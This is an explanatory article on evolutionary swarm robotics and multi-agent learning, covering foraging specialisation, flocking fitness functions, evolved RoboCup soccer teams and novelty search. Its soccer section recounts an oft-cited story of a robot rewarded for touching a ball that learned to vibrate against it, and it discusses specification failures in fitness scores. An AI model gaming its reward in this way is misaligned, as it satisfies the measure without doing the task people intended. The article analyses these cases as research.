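### Droppers and collectors on a slope

The robots in these experiments had different roles in a single shared task, travelling together. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015), the robots split a job into two separate stages. The experiment was modelled on the way some leafcutter ants gather leaves. A few ants climb a tree, cut pieces of leaf and let them fall, while others collect the pieces from the ground and carry them to the nest.

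Four simulated robots had to bring objects from a source at the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. They drove at 15 cm/s on the flat but only 1.5 cm/s uphill. An object dropped on the slope slid down at 1 m/s and came to rest in a cache at the bottom. The fitness function was the number of objects that reached the nest in 5,000 seconds.

Ferrante and colleagues first wrote three strategies by hand: droppers that stay at the top, collectors that stay at the bottom, and generalists that make the whole journey. They tested every possible mix of four robots on the slope and on flat ground. Two droppers and two collectors did best on the slope, with an average of 144.1 objects, while four generalists did best on flat ground, with 120.2.

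They had predicted this. On the slope, a generalist has to climb on every trip, while a dropper climbs only once and gravity moves the objects part of the way. On flat ground, handing objects over saves nothing. Leopardi and colleagues point out in their experiment with two robots that it even adds work, because a dropper and a collector each have to find and grasp every object.

In the main experiment, Ferrante and colleagues left out the ready-made strategies and evolved a single set of rules for all four robots. The raw materials were:

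- three movements: towards a light beyond the source, away from it, or at random;
- two actions: picking up an object and dropping it;
- information about which area the robot was in and whether it was carrying anything;
- a few memory variables, whose meaning evolution could determine.

Obstacle avoidance was always on. The algorithm combined these pieces into rules of the form "while doing this, under these conditions, do that with probability $p$". Each run had 100 groups and lasted 2,000 generations.

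In 13 of 22 runs, the final controller passed most of its objects from one robot to another. No run did this on flat ground. The best controller delivered 135 objects on average, compared with 144.1 for the team whose behavior was written by hand. Ferrante and colleagues report no significant difference, but their test only just missed the usual threshold, so the evolved team may well have been slightly worse.

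Each robot can switch between dropping and collecting. In a typical trial, all four first go up to the source and start dropping objects. Occasionally, one switches and heads down. A robot at the bottom takes an object from the cache to the nest if it finds one, and otherwise continues up to the source. Robots therefore stay at the bottom while the cache has objects in it. After 500 to 1,000 seconds, the team has usually settled into two droppers and two collectors. The robots coordinate through the objects in the cache rather than through messages. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through the traces that individuals leave in their surroundings.

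The same rules worked in larger teams. When Ferrante and colleagues copied the eight best controllers into groups of 20 robots and enlarged the arena to match, the groups delivered on average 4.4 times as many objects with five times as many robots.

Thirteen of the 22 teams divided the work, but not all of them did it well. Two controllers dropped objects and picked them up again all over the arena, which counted as a high degree of division, but they delivered little. Others moved too slowly. Only eight controllers delivered more than about 100 objects. All eight divided the work, and 92% of their objects passed through more than one robot.

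Some of the remaining runs ended with generalists. The hand-written teams show that the fitness function ranks a divided team above a team of generalists on the slope, so generalist foraging was a failure of the search. Ferrante and colleagues also describe these runs as trapped in local optima. In one run, however, the robots were generalists after 500 generations and had divided the work after 1,000. No run that reached a high level of division returned to generalist foraging.

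### What Ferrante and colleagues hoped for and what surprised them

Ferrante and colleagues were looking for specialisation. They built the slope to favour it, predicted that it would be advantageous there, and knew from the hand-written teams which mix scored best. They did not know whether evolution would find a division of labour from such simple pieces, with only the group's total as a guide. They call it surprising that it did, and that robots with identical controllers could specialise.

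The first surprise is the stronger one, but it depends on what counts as starting from scratch, which is how the 2015 researchers described their experiment. The robots could tell the source, slope, cache and nest apart, could detect whether they were carrying something and had a ready-made way of driving to either end of the arena. Van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, saying that the method works given enough knowledge of the task to design suitable behaviours. The second surprise is weaker because Quinn's robots had already shown that identical controllers can take different roles. The new result in 2015 was that the number of robots in each role adjusted itself to the amount of work waiting.

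Van Diggelen and colleagues used two different controllers instead of giving every robot the same one. Their 20 simulated robots had to find the brightest spot in an arena, although no single robot could sense in which direction the light grew stronger. Ten robots received one neural network and ten received another, and both networks evolved together under a single score, the average brightness at the robots' positions. The two groups evolved distinct behaviours, and the swarm performed more robustly with both than with either alone. Because the designer chose the number of groups and their sizes beforehand, evolution only had to determine what each group did, whereas Quinn's and Ferrante's robots also had to work out which robots would take each role.

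### A division that appeared in the control group

Ferrante and colleagues doubted that ordinary neural networks could produce this sort of specialisation in identical robots. They thought the networks would need internal memory, separate modules and a way to switch between modules at random. Eleven years later, a version of this specialisation appeared by accident in robots with a much simpler network.

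In *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) investigated how much evolution it takes for separately evolved droppers and collectors to outperform generalists. To produce the generalists, they evolved groups of two, four, six and eight identical robots on a similar slope, scoring them only on the objects that reached the target area. The robots' network had eight hidden neurons and no memory. In three of the five runs with eight robots, the robots unexpectedly specialized. Each kept to its own part of the arena and avoided crossing the slope. Those that started near the source acted as droppers, and those that started near the cache or the target acted as collectors.

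This is a clearer surprise than the one in 2015, because these runs were supposed to produce robots that don't specialise. However, the mechanism is cruder. The robots started at random places in the arena, so most groups of eight would have begun with some at the top and some at the bottom. Nothing in the description suggests that they could rebalance as Ferrante's robots did. If all eight began near the target, they would presumably wait at the cache for objects that no robot was sending down.

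Group size seems to have mattered. Leopardi and colleagues report this division only in groups of eight, and separately evolved specialists gained an advantage earlier in larger groups. Generalists were at least as good as specialists up to a total budget of 1,000 generations with two robots, 300 with four, 100 with six and 30 with eight. The droppers and collectors had to share that budget. Beyond those points, the differences were not always statistically significant for groups of two and six. Still, the trend helps to explain why generalists won in the earlier two-robot experiment, which stopped after 100 generations, although it used a different robot and simulator.

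A related idea is that generalists do well as long as they can all work at the same time. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) tested this and found a moderate negative correlation between how much a task's parts allowed simultaneous work and how much the agents specialised. On Ferrante's flat ground, four robots could forage side by side, and they remained generalists. On a slope with eight robots, each extra generalist gets in the others' way as it climbs. That may be why the larger groups divided the work, but Leopardi and colleagues have not tested this. They plan to find out at what group size the division appears consistently without any reward for it.

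## Flocks that broke apart when robots were scored on their neighbours

The foraging robots were easy to score by counting the objects in the nest. Flocking robots don't deliver objects that can be counted. They have to stay together, avoid collisions and head the same way, and a designer has to turn that description into a number.

In *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviors in Synthetic Fish* (1996), Zaera, Cliff and Bruten reported a failed attempt to evolve schooling in simulated fish. They rewarded the fish for matching their neighbours' speed or for keeping a certain distance from them. The fish learned to gather and to spread out, but not to school. The researchers argued that schooling is difficult to score because it arises from many interacting factors, which a simple formula can hardly capture. They knew of no study of real or artificial animals that measured it with a single number.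 Nearly twenty years later, Trianni and López-Ibáñez still described coordinated motion as a typical case in which people understand the behaviour well but have no fitness function for it.

The 1996 result is hard to check because, as Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues point out in *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (2019), Zaera and colleagues neither specified the fitness functions they tried nor analysed the resulting behaviour in quantitative detail. The problem may have been the search rather than the fitness functions. Felt and Koonce, students at Swarthmore College, listed several reasons to suspect this in *Evolving Flocking Navigation Controllers for Adaptive Swarms* (2012). The fish had neural networks with only five hidden neurons, evolution stopped after 100 generations, and the simulation included three-dimensional vision, mass and drag.

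Felt and Koonce used a flat world with almost no physics, more flexible networks and, in most experiments, 1,000 generations. They scored groups of ten on the distances between members. With their first formula, the group collapsed into a clump. When they added a penalty for crowding, it formed a well-spaced cluster that looked like a flock, but in longer simulations its members kept drifting apart. Rewards for staying near the centre of the group or matching its direction didn't produce a flock either. Felt and Koonce agreed with Zaera and colleagues that a good fitness function is at least as hard to write as a flocking program. They report few numbers, so it's unclear how much of their trouble came from the formulas and how much from the search.

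### An energy score instead of a schooling score

Ward, Gobet and Kendall (2001) tried to evolve schooling without scoring it. In *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology*, they let simulated prey and predators evolve together. Prey gained 20 units of energy from a piece of food, and lost 1 for each move, 3 for a collision and 15 for a predator's bite. Pairs with more energy when they mated were more likely to become parents of the next generation. Biologists think real fish school partly for protection and to find food, so schools might also appear in the simulation.

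Over ten runs of 25 generations, the prey were on average 122 units apart, compared with 152 at their random starting positions. Ward and colleagues took this as a sign of schooling. But the prey were also closer to food than at the start, 121 units away on average compared with 174, and the two distances were strongly correlated (0.91), so the prey may simply have met at the food. Ward and colleagues distinguish a shoal, whose fish share an area, from a school, whose fish move like a single organism, but distance alone can't show which of these the prey formed.

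They also repeated the experiment without predators, and the spacing between prey did not change significantly. They still concluded that predators were key, and suggested that their distance measure had missed the effect. In another experiment they changed the energy values to favour closeness, so that mating added energy and eating had no effect. They report that the prey then schooled, but "observation was the only measure available". Ramos and colleagues looked at the published images and saw several groups of prey breaking up, whereas a school would have been one group moving in a common direction.

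Ward and colleagues selected on energy, so they did not need a schooling score for selection, but they still had to measure schooling to know whether it had evolved.

### Three rules for one bird

Most attempts to evolve flocks draw on three rules from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), who would return to the subject with EvoFlock in 2026, set them out in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* as a way to animate a flock without scripting every bird's path. Each simulated bird, or boid, follows the same rules, listed here in order of priority:

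1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

All three rules concern only nearby birds. Reynolds argued that real birds must also rely mainly on their neighbours, because natural flocks don't seem to have a maximum size and no bird could keep track of thousands of others. The rules determine how each bird steers, but they don't measure how good the flock is. Reynolds admitted that the simulation's success was hard to measure objectively, and relied partly on the evidence that many viewers recognised a flock at once.

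Ramos and colleagues turned these steering rules into a fitness function. Their simulated robots were discs 10 cm across, with a top speed of 10 cm/s. Each robot could sense the nearest robot in each of four directions, as well as the difference between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours. Both senses had a range of 25 cm. The robots carried identical neural networks, and the algorithm tested each of 100 candidate networks in 24 trials of 300 seconds, with groups of 5, 8, 11 and 16 robots on an unbounded plane. The score was

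$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(C_t + S_t + A_t\right) + M$$

with these terms:

- Cohesion, $C_t$, rises towards 1 as robots get closer to their neighbours and falls to 0 at the limit of sensor range.
- Separation, $S_t$, is a penalty equal to the share of robots that are in a collision.
- Alignment, $A_t$, measures how well each robot and its neighbours agree on a direction, averaged over all the robots. A robot scores 1 for full agreement and 0 if it has no neighbours.
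- Movement, $M$, is the average distance the robots have moved from their starting positions, divided by 5 metres and capped at 1.

The maximum is 3. Ramos and colleagues added the movement term after initial experiments with only the three rules. In those experiments the robots flocked, but only around their starting positions, because the formula did not reward them for going anywhere. The new term was easy to satisfy, since a robot at top speed covers 5 metres in 50 seconds.

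### Equal scores for one flock and for two

Ramos and colleagues ran the evolution 30 times, for 6,000 generations each, and tested the best controller in 400 new trials. It scored 2.70 out of 3, yet its swarm split into two in almost half of the trials. The swarm ended in 1.42 groups on average. Robots counted as one group if a chain of neighbours, each within 25 cm of the next, connected them.

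They then rewrote two of the terms to cover the whole swarm. The new cohesion term was $1/G$, where $G$ is the number of groups. The new alignment term was

$$A^g = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_k}\right|$$

where $\theta_k$ is the heading of robot $k$ and $N$ is the number of robots. The formula treats each heading as an arrow of length 1 and measures the length of the average arrow. If all the robots head the same way, the result is 1, and if their headings cancel out, it is 0. The separation term stayed as it was, because the number of collisions is the same either way.

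For example, suppose eight robots never collide, have all travelled more than 5 metres and score 0.8 for closeness to their neighbours. They may form one flock, or two flocks of four that are a metre or more apart.

| Arrangement | Score based on neighbours | Score based on the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| One flock of eight | 0.8 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.8 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Two flocks of four, heading the same way | 0.8 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 |
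| Two flocks of four, heading in opposite directions | 0.8 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 |

The neighbour-based score is the same in all three cases, because every robot is close to its neighbours and moving in the same direction as them, and the robots in the other flock are too far away to count as neighbours. The movement term doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it averages the distances each robot covers. If it measured how far the centre of the swarm moved, as the scores of Quinn and of Trianni and López-Ibáñez did, two flocks heading in opposite directions would earn nothing for movement.

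The neighbour-based score discourages robots from travelling alone, since a robot with no neighbours gets no alignment points. But a single neighbour is enough to earn them, so selection doesn't favour a swarm that stays together. This is a mild specification failure, since the formula scores a broken swarm as highly as a whole one, but no higher.

Changing the weights can't fix this. The arrangements in the example score the same on every neighbour-based term, so they tie whatever the weights are. Ramos and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the alignment term, and then on the cohesion term, and every time the swarm quickly broke up into smaller flocks. In the 2003 work with four robots, changing a weight was enough because the flock already scored highest under the formula.

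### Circling before departure

Ramos and colleagues repeated the 30 runs with the whole-swarm score, then ran another 30 without the score's alignment term. The table compares the best controller from each set.

| Measure | Scored on neighbours | Scored as a whole | Scored as a whole, no reward for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups at the end | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Alignment of the whole swarm | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
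| Share of robots in the largest group | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Fitness, with the maximum possible | 2.70 of 3 | 2.87 of 3 | 1.95 of 2 |

The robots had the same sensors in all three sets. Even when the formula covered the whole swarm, each robot could sense only what was within 25 cm, so two flocks that had moved apart could meet again only by luck. A controller could therefore score well only by keeping the swarm from splitting.

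The best whole-swarm controller evolved a behaviour that no term in the fitness formula specifies. At the start of a trial, the robots drive in small circles around their initial positions for about 30 seconds, then set off together. Because they start at random positions, some may have no other robot within range. Circling lets them find their neighbours and line up with them before any robot leaves.

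Under the formula, this delay lowers the score only slightly. Thirty seconds is a tenth of the trial, so even a swarm with no alignment during that time would lose only 0.1 points. If the swarm set off at once and left one robot behind, the number of groups would rise from one to two, which would lower the score by 0.5 points over a full trial. The delay doesn't reduce the movement score, because the robots still have plenty of time to cover 5 metres. The robots also circled first when alignment earned no points, and in three further runs with groups of up to 40 robots.

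The controller from the last set reached an alignment of 0.96 although its formula had no alignment term. Ramos and colleagues explain this in a similar way. A robot that turns when its neighbours turn stays within range of them, so a swarm that has to travel without splitting does best if all its robots head the same way. This result is more informative than the other whole-swarm figures because the full whole-swarm formula rewarded both the number of groups and alignment, so its best controller could be expected to do well on them.

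The whole-swarm cohesion term also has a limitation, because it gives a swarm of 16 the same 0.5 points whether one robot strays or the swarm splits in half. Ramos and colleagues consider an even split worse, so they measured the size of the largest group separately. With the full whole-swarm score, an average of 9% of the robots were outside the largest group at the end of a trial. If every split produced two groups, about 19% of the trials ended in a split, and those splits must have been nearly even to leave so many robots outside the largest group.

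### Three controllers out of ninety

The comparison uses only one controller from each set of 30 runs. The 400 trials tested that controller and not the other 29, so we don't know how many runs with the whole-swarm score still produced swarms that split. The small difference between 1.19 and 1.10 groups may reflect only which controller happened to rank highest in each set, so it is not good evidence that removing the alignment term helps.

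The claim that neighbour-based scores lead to fragmentation has better support. The example gives a reason to expect it, and the swarms also broke up in all the experiments with different weights. However, Ramos and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with robots that had no inertia and could turn or stop almost at once. They expected inertia to matter and were already working on robots that have it, such as small boats.

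Their results also partly answer Zaera and colleagues, because a short formula was enough to evolve flocking. But finding it took several attempts. The early versions did not reward travelling, and the next ones did not reward staying together as a single flock.

### Boids in open space

Reynolds came across similar fragmentation in 2026, nearly forty years after writing the three rules. Reynolds described a 1993 attempt to evolve flocks as "not very successful". EvoFlock did much better by tuning a hand-written flocking program. Its spacing score depends only on each boid's distance from its nearest neighbour, and is highest when their centres are two to four body diameters apart. The boids evolved in a tightly enclosed space full of obstacles, where they flocked well and flew nearly parallel to their neighbours.

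Reynolds had not known whether parallel flight would need its own score, and was surprised that it didn't. This agrees with the 2019 result, but in both cases the designers had already supplied a means of matching direction, which evolution only had to use. The robots had a sensor for their neighbours' heading, and the flocking program had a rule for matching direction, with three of the program's 15 adjustable numbers devoted to it.

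When Reynolds moved the tuned boids into open space, small "subflocks" headed off in different directions and stopped interacting. The spacing score allows this because a boid gets full marks for having just one neighbour at the right distance. During evolution, the walls had probably hidden the problem by keeping groups from getting far apart. The change of surroundings may also have contributed, since the algorithm had tuned the boids for constant close encounters with obstacles. Flocks split less in a version with an extra reward for curved flight, which Reynolds had added to make the motion look more playful.

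## Soccer teams in which every player chased the ball

Reynolds's boids met unfamiliar surroundings only after evolution had finished. In a sport, the surroundings include an opposing team, and if that team is also evolving, a strategy that scores well in one generation can score badly in a later one. Luke's *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97* describes how simulated soccer teams got stuck on a strategy in which all eleven players chased the ball, and how they eventually abandoned it.

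Luke and a group of undergraduates at the University of Maryland entered the team in the 1997 simulation league of RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament. A separate program controlled each of a side's eleven players. It received noisy information about what the player could see and sent back commands to turn, dash or kick. All the other entrants wrote their teams' decision-making by hand.

### Evolving a program for a team

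Luke's group used genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of the weights of a neural network. The algorithm stores each program as a tree in which every branching point is a function and the branches below it supply the inputs. It makes new programs by swapping branches between two parent programs or replacing a branch with a random one.

Every player had one tree for running and another for kicking. The group supplied the functions, including some difficult skills. For example, `(ball)` gave the direction to run to intercept the ball, `(home)` the way back to the player's starting position, and `(kick-goal!)` a shot at goal. A running tree could look like this:

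`(if-v (mate-closer) (home) (ball))`

A player with this tree goes home if a team-mate is closer to the ball, and otherwise goes to the ball. A program that just chases the ball is even simpler, with only `(ball)` in the running tree and `(kick-goal!)` in the kicking tree, so it was among the shortest the algorithm could produce.

The algorithm selected whole teams, so the researchers didn't have to divide the credit for a win among the players. In some runs, all eleven players shared one pair of trees. In others, the researchers divided the team into six squads of one or two players, each with its own pair. Squads allow more specialisation, but the algorithm has to evolve twelve trees instead of two.

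Each team's fitness came from one game against a randomly chosen opponent from the same population. The final run had 128 teams, so each generation took 64 games instead of the 8,128 needed for every team to play every other. The group also shortened the games from ten minutes to between 20 seconds and a minute. The final run still took several months on a supercomputer.

### Why chasing paid, and why it stopped paying

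Most of the players in the first random teams wandered about, spun in place or stared at the ball. In one early game, one team ran away from the ball and the other ran away from the first team. The few players that happened to run to the ball and shoot got enormous scores, and soon whole teams were running to the ball and shooting. Luke called this "kiddie-soccer".

The first fitness function combined goals with time in possession, average ball position, successful passes and other factors. Under that score, whole populations converged on kiddie soccer or something equally poor. The group then switched to goal difference alone. Kiddie soccer still appeared, but better strategies eventually replaced it. A few players began to hang back near their own goal, which stopped easy long-distance shots. Later, players spread out over the field and passed to their teammates.

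According to Luke, chasing succeeded early on because the opponents had no defence. An invented example shows how chasing can become a disadvantage. Suppose whichever team reaches a loose ball first takes a shot, which goes in 80% of the time against an undefended goal and 20% against a defended one. A team that keeps some players back defends its goal but reaches fewer balls first. The table gives each team's expected goal difference per loose ball.

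| Opponent | Everyone chases | Some players stay back |
|---|---|---|
| A helpless team, which reaches 5% of balls against chasers and 15% against a team that defends | 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.65 |
| A team of chasers, which reaches 50% and 60% | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| A team that defends, which reaches 40% and 50% | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.20 | 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0 |

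Against helpless opponents, chasing wins by a larger margin than defending, because there is almost nothing to defend against. Once the other teams chase too, defending is better, but a half-learned defence can be worse than none. If the players who stay back don't yet block any shots, their team loses by an average of 0.16 goals per ball against chasers (0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8). That would make chasing a local optimum for a while, even though a working defence would beat it.

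Biologists and computer scientists call this kind of mutual adaptation coevolution, although Luke preferred "competitive fitness" for teams from a single population. Fitness was always measured by goal difference, but a team's score depended on which other teams were in the population. So the task gets harder as the teams improve, without anyone having to write a series of suitable opponents. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) gives a more recent example with four-legged robots. After three rounds of training, an attacker had learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal, and the defender had learned to move across and intercept the rebound.

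It is harder to say what went wrong under the original mixed score. A crowd around the ball probably gets plenty of possession, so the formula may have ranked chasing above better soccer, which would be a specification failure. Alternatively, it may have ranked better soccer higher but made it harder to reach. Luke doesn't give the weights, and nobody seems to have scored one of the later, better teams with the old formula.

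### Two wins and an anecdote

Before the tournament, Luke's group played the twenty best teams against one another and entered the winner, whose players all shared one program. It beat its first two opponents, both written by hand, before losing, and it received the RoboCup Scientific Challenge Award. The squad teams had begun to form separate attacking and defending squads but were not yet good enough. Luke suspected that they would have overtaken the others with more time. In hindsight, he would have used two or three larger squads.

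Luke calls the observations of how play developed "admittedly anecdotal" because the runs took too long to repeat enough times for statistical analysis. The report has no count of how many populations got stuck on kiddie soccer under each score, so the only evidence that switching to goal difference helped is the group's impression of a few runs.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) give better measurements of the same sequence in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They trained simulated players for two-against-two games using reinforcement learning, in which a player adjusts its own network to collect more reward. Early in training, the players ran at the ball as fast as they could, and the share of time that team-mates spent at least 5 metres apart fell. Later they spread out again, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common.

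Liu and colleagues also tested a player that had the ball, with two opponents in front and a team-mate to one side. In 100 trials, an early version of the player made no passes when the team-mate was on one side and 31 when the team-mate was on the other. A much later version made 76 and 56 respectively. These players learned differently from Luke's, so the results support the order in which the behaviours appeared more than they support Luke's explanation for it.

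But running at the ball is not always a sign of bad teamwork. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) reports the same early rush towards the ball in two-against-two games, where a higher speed towards the ball went together with more passing.

### Andre and Teller's list of rewards

A year after Luke's team, another evolved team entered RoboCup and got a very different score. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) wanted their players to learn from the simulator's basic commands, without Luke's ready-made skills. Each of the eleven players had its own program, and the team shared eight subroutines. Learning to run to the ball and kick it was very slow, so Andre and Teller started the subroutines off with crude versions, written in about two hours, that evolution could then change.

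A random team has so little to build on that it hardly ever scores. In a draft from before the competition, Andre and Teller compare scoring even once to finding "a needle in a haystack". They therefore rewarded a series of easier achievements, listed here from least to most important. Lower fitness scores were better, so they rewarded teams by reducing their penalties.

| Reward | How a player or team earned it | Largest effect on the score |
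|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Moving, and seeing the ball from closer than at the start | 0.001 |
| Kicking | Kicking the ball when it was within reach | 0.01 |
| Sides | Keeping the ball towards the opponents' end | 0.1 |
| Being "alive" | Turning and running forward at least once | 1 |
| Goals | One point per goal | 10 |
| Result | 10 penalty points for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 30 |

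The opponents also became harder in stages. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players that stood still and kicked any ball that came close, and then against the 1997 champions from Humboldt University. Teams that scored against the champions went on to play one another. A team that failed a stage got the worst possible score for every game it missed.

Andre and Teller intended each reward to outweigh all the lesser ones combined, so that the small ones would stop mattering once a team could score goals. This works well for goals, each of which is worth about nine times as much as the three smallest rewards together. The order is less strict among teams that haven't scored. Moving the ball's average position forward by a twentieth of the scale improves the score by 0.005, but going from the worst kicking record to the best improves it by 0.01. A team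 with no goals could therefore gain more by kicking often than by moving the ball up the field.

At the 1998 tournament, the team won one game, lost one and drew with the team that won their group. Seventeen teams placed above it. Andre and Teller credit the draw to an offside trap, in which defenders move up the field to leave attackers in an illegal position. The trap had evolved in games against the 1997 champions, although none of the listed rewards was for using one. They call the trap a non-human style of play, but human defenders use it too.

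### The player that vibrated at the ball

Andre and Teller are better known for a story that isn't in their paper. In the story, they rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to go to the ball and "vibrate" against it, touching it as often as possible. The story appears in many collections of algorithms that behaved in unintended ways.

The earliest printed source that these collections cite is *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which credits the story to Andre and Teller. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of such cases, cites that paper as the original source and a website as the place where its compilers found the story. The list therefore adds no independent evidence. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the episode as something that "might" happen.

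The story is quite credible because it appeared in print within a year or so of the tournament and names the people who would have known. Andre was also at Berkeley, where Ng, Harada and Russell worked. But there is no published reward formula, recording or number of runs, and it isn't clear that the robot belonged to the 1998 team.

The rewards that Andre and Teller published would not have encouraged vibrating. According to the draft, a kick earned credit only if the player saw the ball roll out of kicking range, and the total credit for kicking was limited. They may have added these conditions after watching a player vibrate, but neither version of the paper gives a reason for them. One robot can vibrate at a ball alone, so vibrating was not a group strategy.

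Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a certain form of extra reward can't cause this problem. As Murphy explains, the designer assigns every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays for a change from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the learner discounts future rewards. Take $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, and suppose that touching the ball has a potential of 1 and not touching it has a potential of 0. The player earns 1 point on reaching the ball and loses 1 point on leaving it. Over a whole game, the payments add up to

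$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

so the total depends only on the first and last situations. A player that touches the ball a hundred times earns no more than one that touches it once. Such a reward is purely a process helper, since it can't change which behaviour is best. The designer still has to find a potential that points the players in a useful direction.

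### Goals alone or help along the way

Luke's experience seems to favour a fitness score that counts only goals, while Andre and Teller's seems to favour a detailed one, but their players started with very different abilities. Luke had worried that most early games would end 0–0, so that selection could not distinguish between teams. Instead, early games were very high-scoring, because running to the ball and shooting were built-in functions. Andre and Teller started their players with only crude versions of running to the ball and kicking it, so they put more knowledge of soccer into the fitness score. Goal difference alone would probably have done very little to guide the evolution of their first teams.

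A detailed score also needs weights, and poorly chosen weights can lead a team to keep doing only the easy part of the task. Luke's group removed the extra rewards, while Andre and Teller made them too small to outweigh a goal. Neither group reports trying the other's score on its own team, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed to either result.

Liu and colleagues combined the two. Their players earned extra reward for running towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, but match results decided which players the others copied. Copying a player included copying the weights it put on each reward. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to nothing, then grew again late in training, so these players, like Luke's, learned to attack before they learned to defend.

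Another option is to reward spreading out directly. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) describes rewarding simulated players for their average distance from their team-mates, to stop them from clustering. This addresses the clustering, but players can earn the reward without playing well, just as Luke's players could gain possession without playing well. Luke's later teams spread out without any such reward because it helped them win.

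Full eleven-against-eleven games are still difficult to learn. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected the RoboCup simulator to current reinforcement learning methods and trained teams for 30 million steps. The teams lost to a standard hand-written opponent by nearly 13 goals on average. Their training was short, however, compared with the 80 billion steps used for Liu and colleagues' later player, which had only one team-mate to coordinate with.

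## A shared charging station and the search for novelty

Luke's soccer teams stopped chasing the ball after the researchers simplified the score. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen went further and selected controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for success. In one of their two tasks, this worked much better than selecting on the score.

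### Gathering and charging

Gomes and colleagues simulated homogeneous groups of round robots in a walled arena 3 metres square. Each robot was 8 cm across, had a top speed of 12 cm/s, and could detect other robots only within 25 cm. A trial lasted 250 seconds.

In the gathering task, seven robots started at least 50 cm apart and had to form a single cluster. Their score was 1 minus their average distance from the centre of the group at the end of the trial, with distances scaled to run from 0 to 1.

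In the charging task, five robots each started with 1,000 units of energy. A robot used 5 units per second when it stood still and 10 at full speed. A station in the middle of the arena supplied 100 units per second, but only to one stationary robot at a time. Even a motionless robot would run out after 200 seconds without charging, so the robots had to find the station and take turns. Energy was plentiful, since the station could supply twice what five robots used at full speed.

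Each method had 30 runs per task, with 200 candidate controllers. The runs lasted 250 generations for gathering and 400 for charging.

### A score that rewarded standing still

The fitness function for charging was

$$F = 0.9\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\,\bar{e}$$

where $n$ is the number of robots alive at the end, $N$ is the size of the group, and $\bar{e}$ is the robots' average energy over the whole trial, as a share of a full battery. Dead robots count as having no energy.

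The energy term was meant to ease the bootstrap problem. Only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of their ten trials, and without the term the rest would have scored zero. With it, some behaviours score higher than others even if every robot dies. The table gives approximate scores calculated from the formula and the rates of energy use, except in the last row, which gives the practical maximum that Gomes and colleagues report.

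| Behaviour of the five robots | Survivors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All drive at full speed and never charge | 0 | 0.02 |
| All stand still and never charge | 0 | 0.04 |
| One occupies the station and the others run out of energy | 1 | 0.22 |
| All share the station | 5 | 0.98 |

The formula ranks sharing far above everything else, so this is not a specification failure. The problem, shown in the first two rows, is that the score is deceptive. A robot that slows down raises its score by making its battery last longer, but it also becomes less likely to find the station. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

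Ten of the 30 fitness-based runs came close to the maximum score. Another ten never produced a group in which even one robot reliably survived. In some of these, the robots hardly moved until their batteries ran out. In others, they drove slowly in small circles until one found the station and stayed there for the rest of the trial, while the other four died. This second behaviour is probably hard to improve on because a controller that learns to leave the station before it learns to return may lose its one survivor.

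### Rewarding difference instead of success

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, changes how the algorithm chooses parents and leaves the rest of the evolutionary cycle alone. In the version that Gomes and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Simulate a group and describe its behaviour by a list of numbers, called a behaviour descriptor. The simplest one for the charging task had two numbers: the share of robots alive at the end, and the average energy of the robots while they were alive.
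2. Measure the distance between this descriptor and those of other groups, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Average the distances to the $k$ nearest ones. This is the novelty score,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $x$ is the new behaviour and $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Gomes and colleagues set $k$ to 15.

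4. Choose parents by their novelty score. Fitness plays no part.
5. Add a few of the new behaviours to the archive, so that repeating them later earns little. Each had a 2% chance of going in.
6. Keep a copy of the controller with the highest fitness so far, because the population may move on and lose it.

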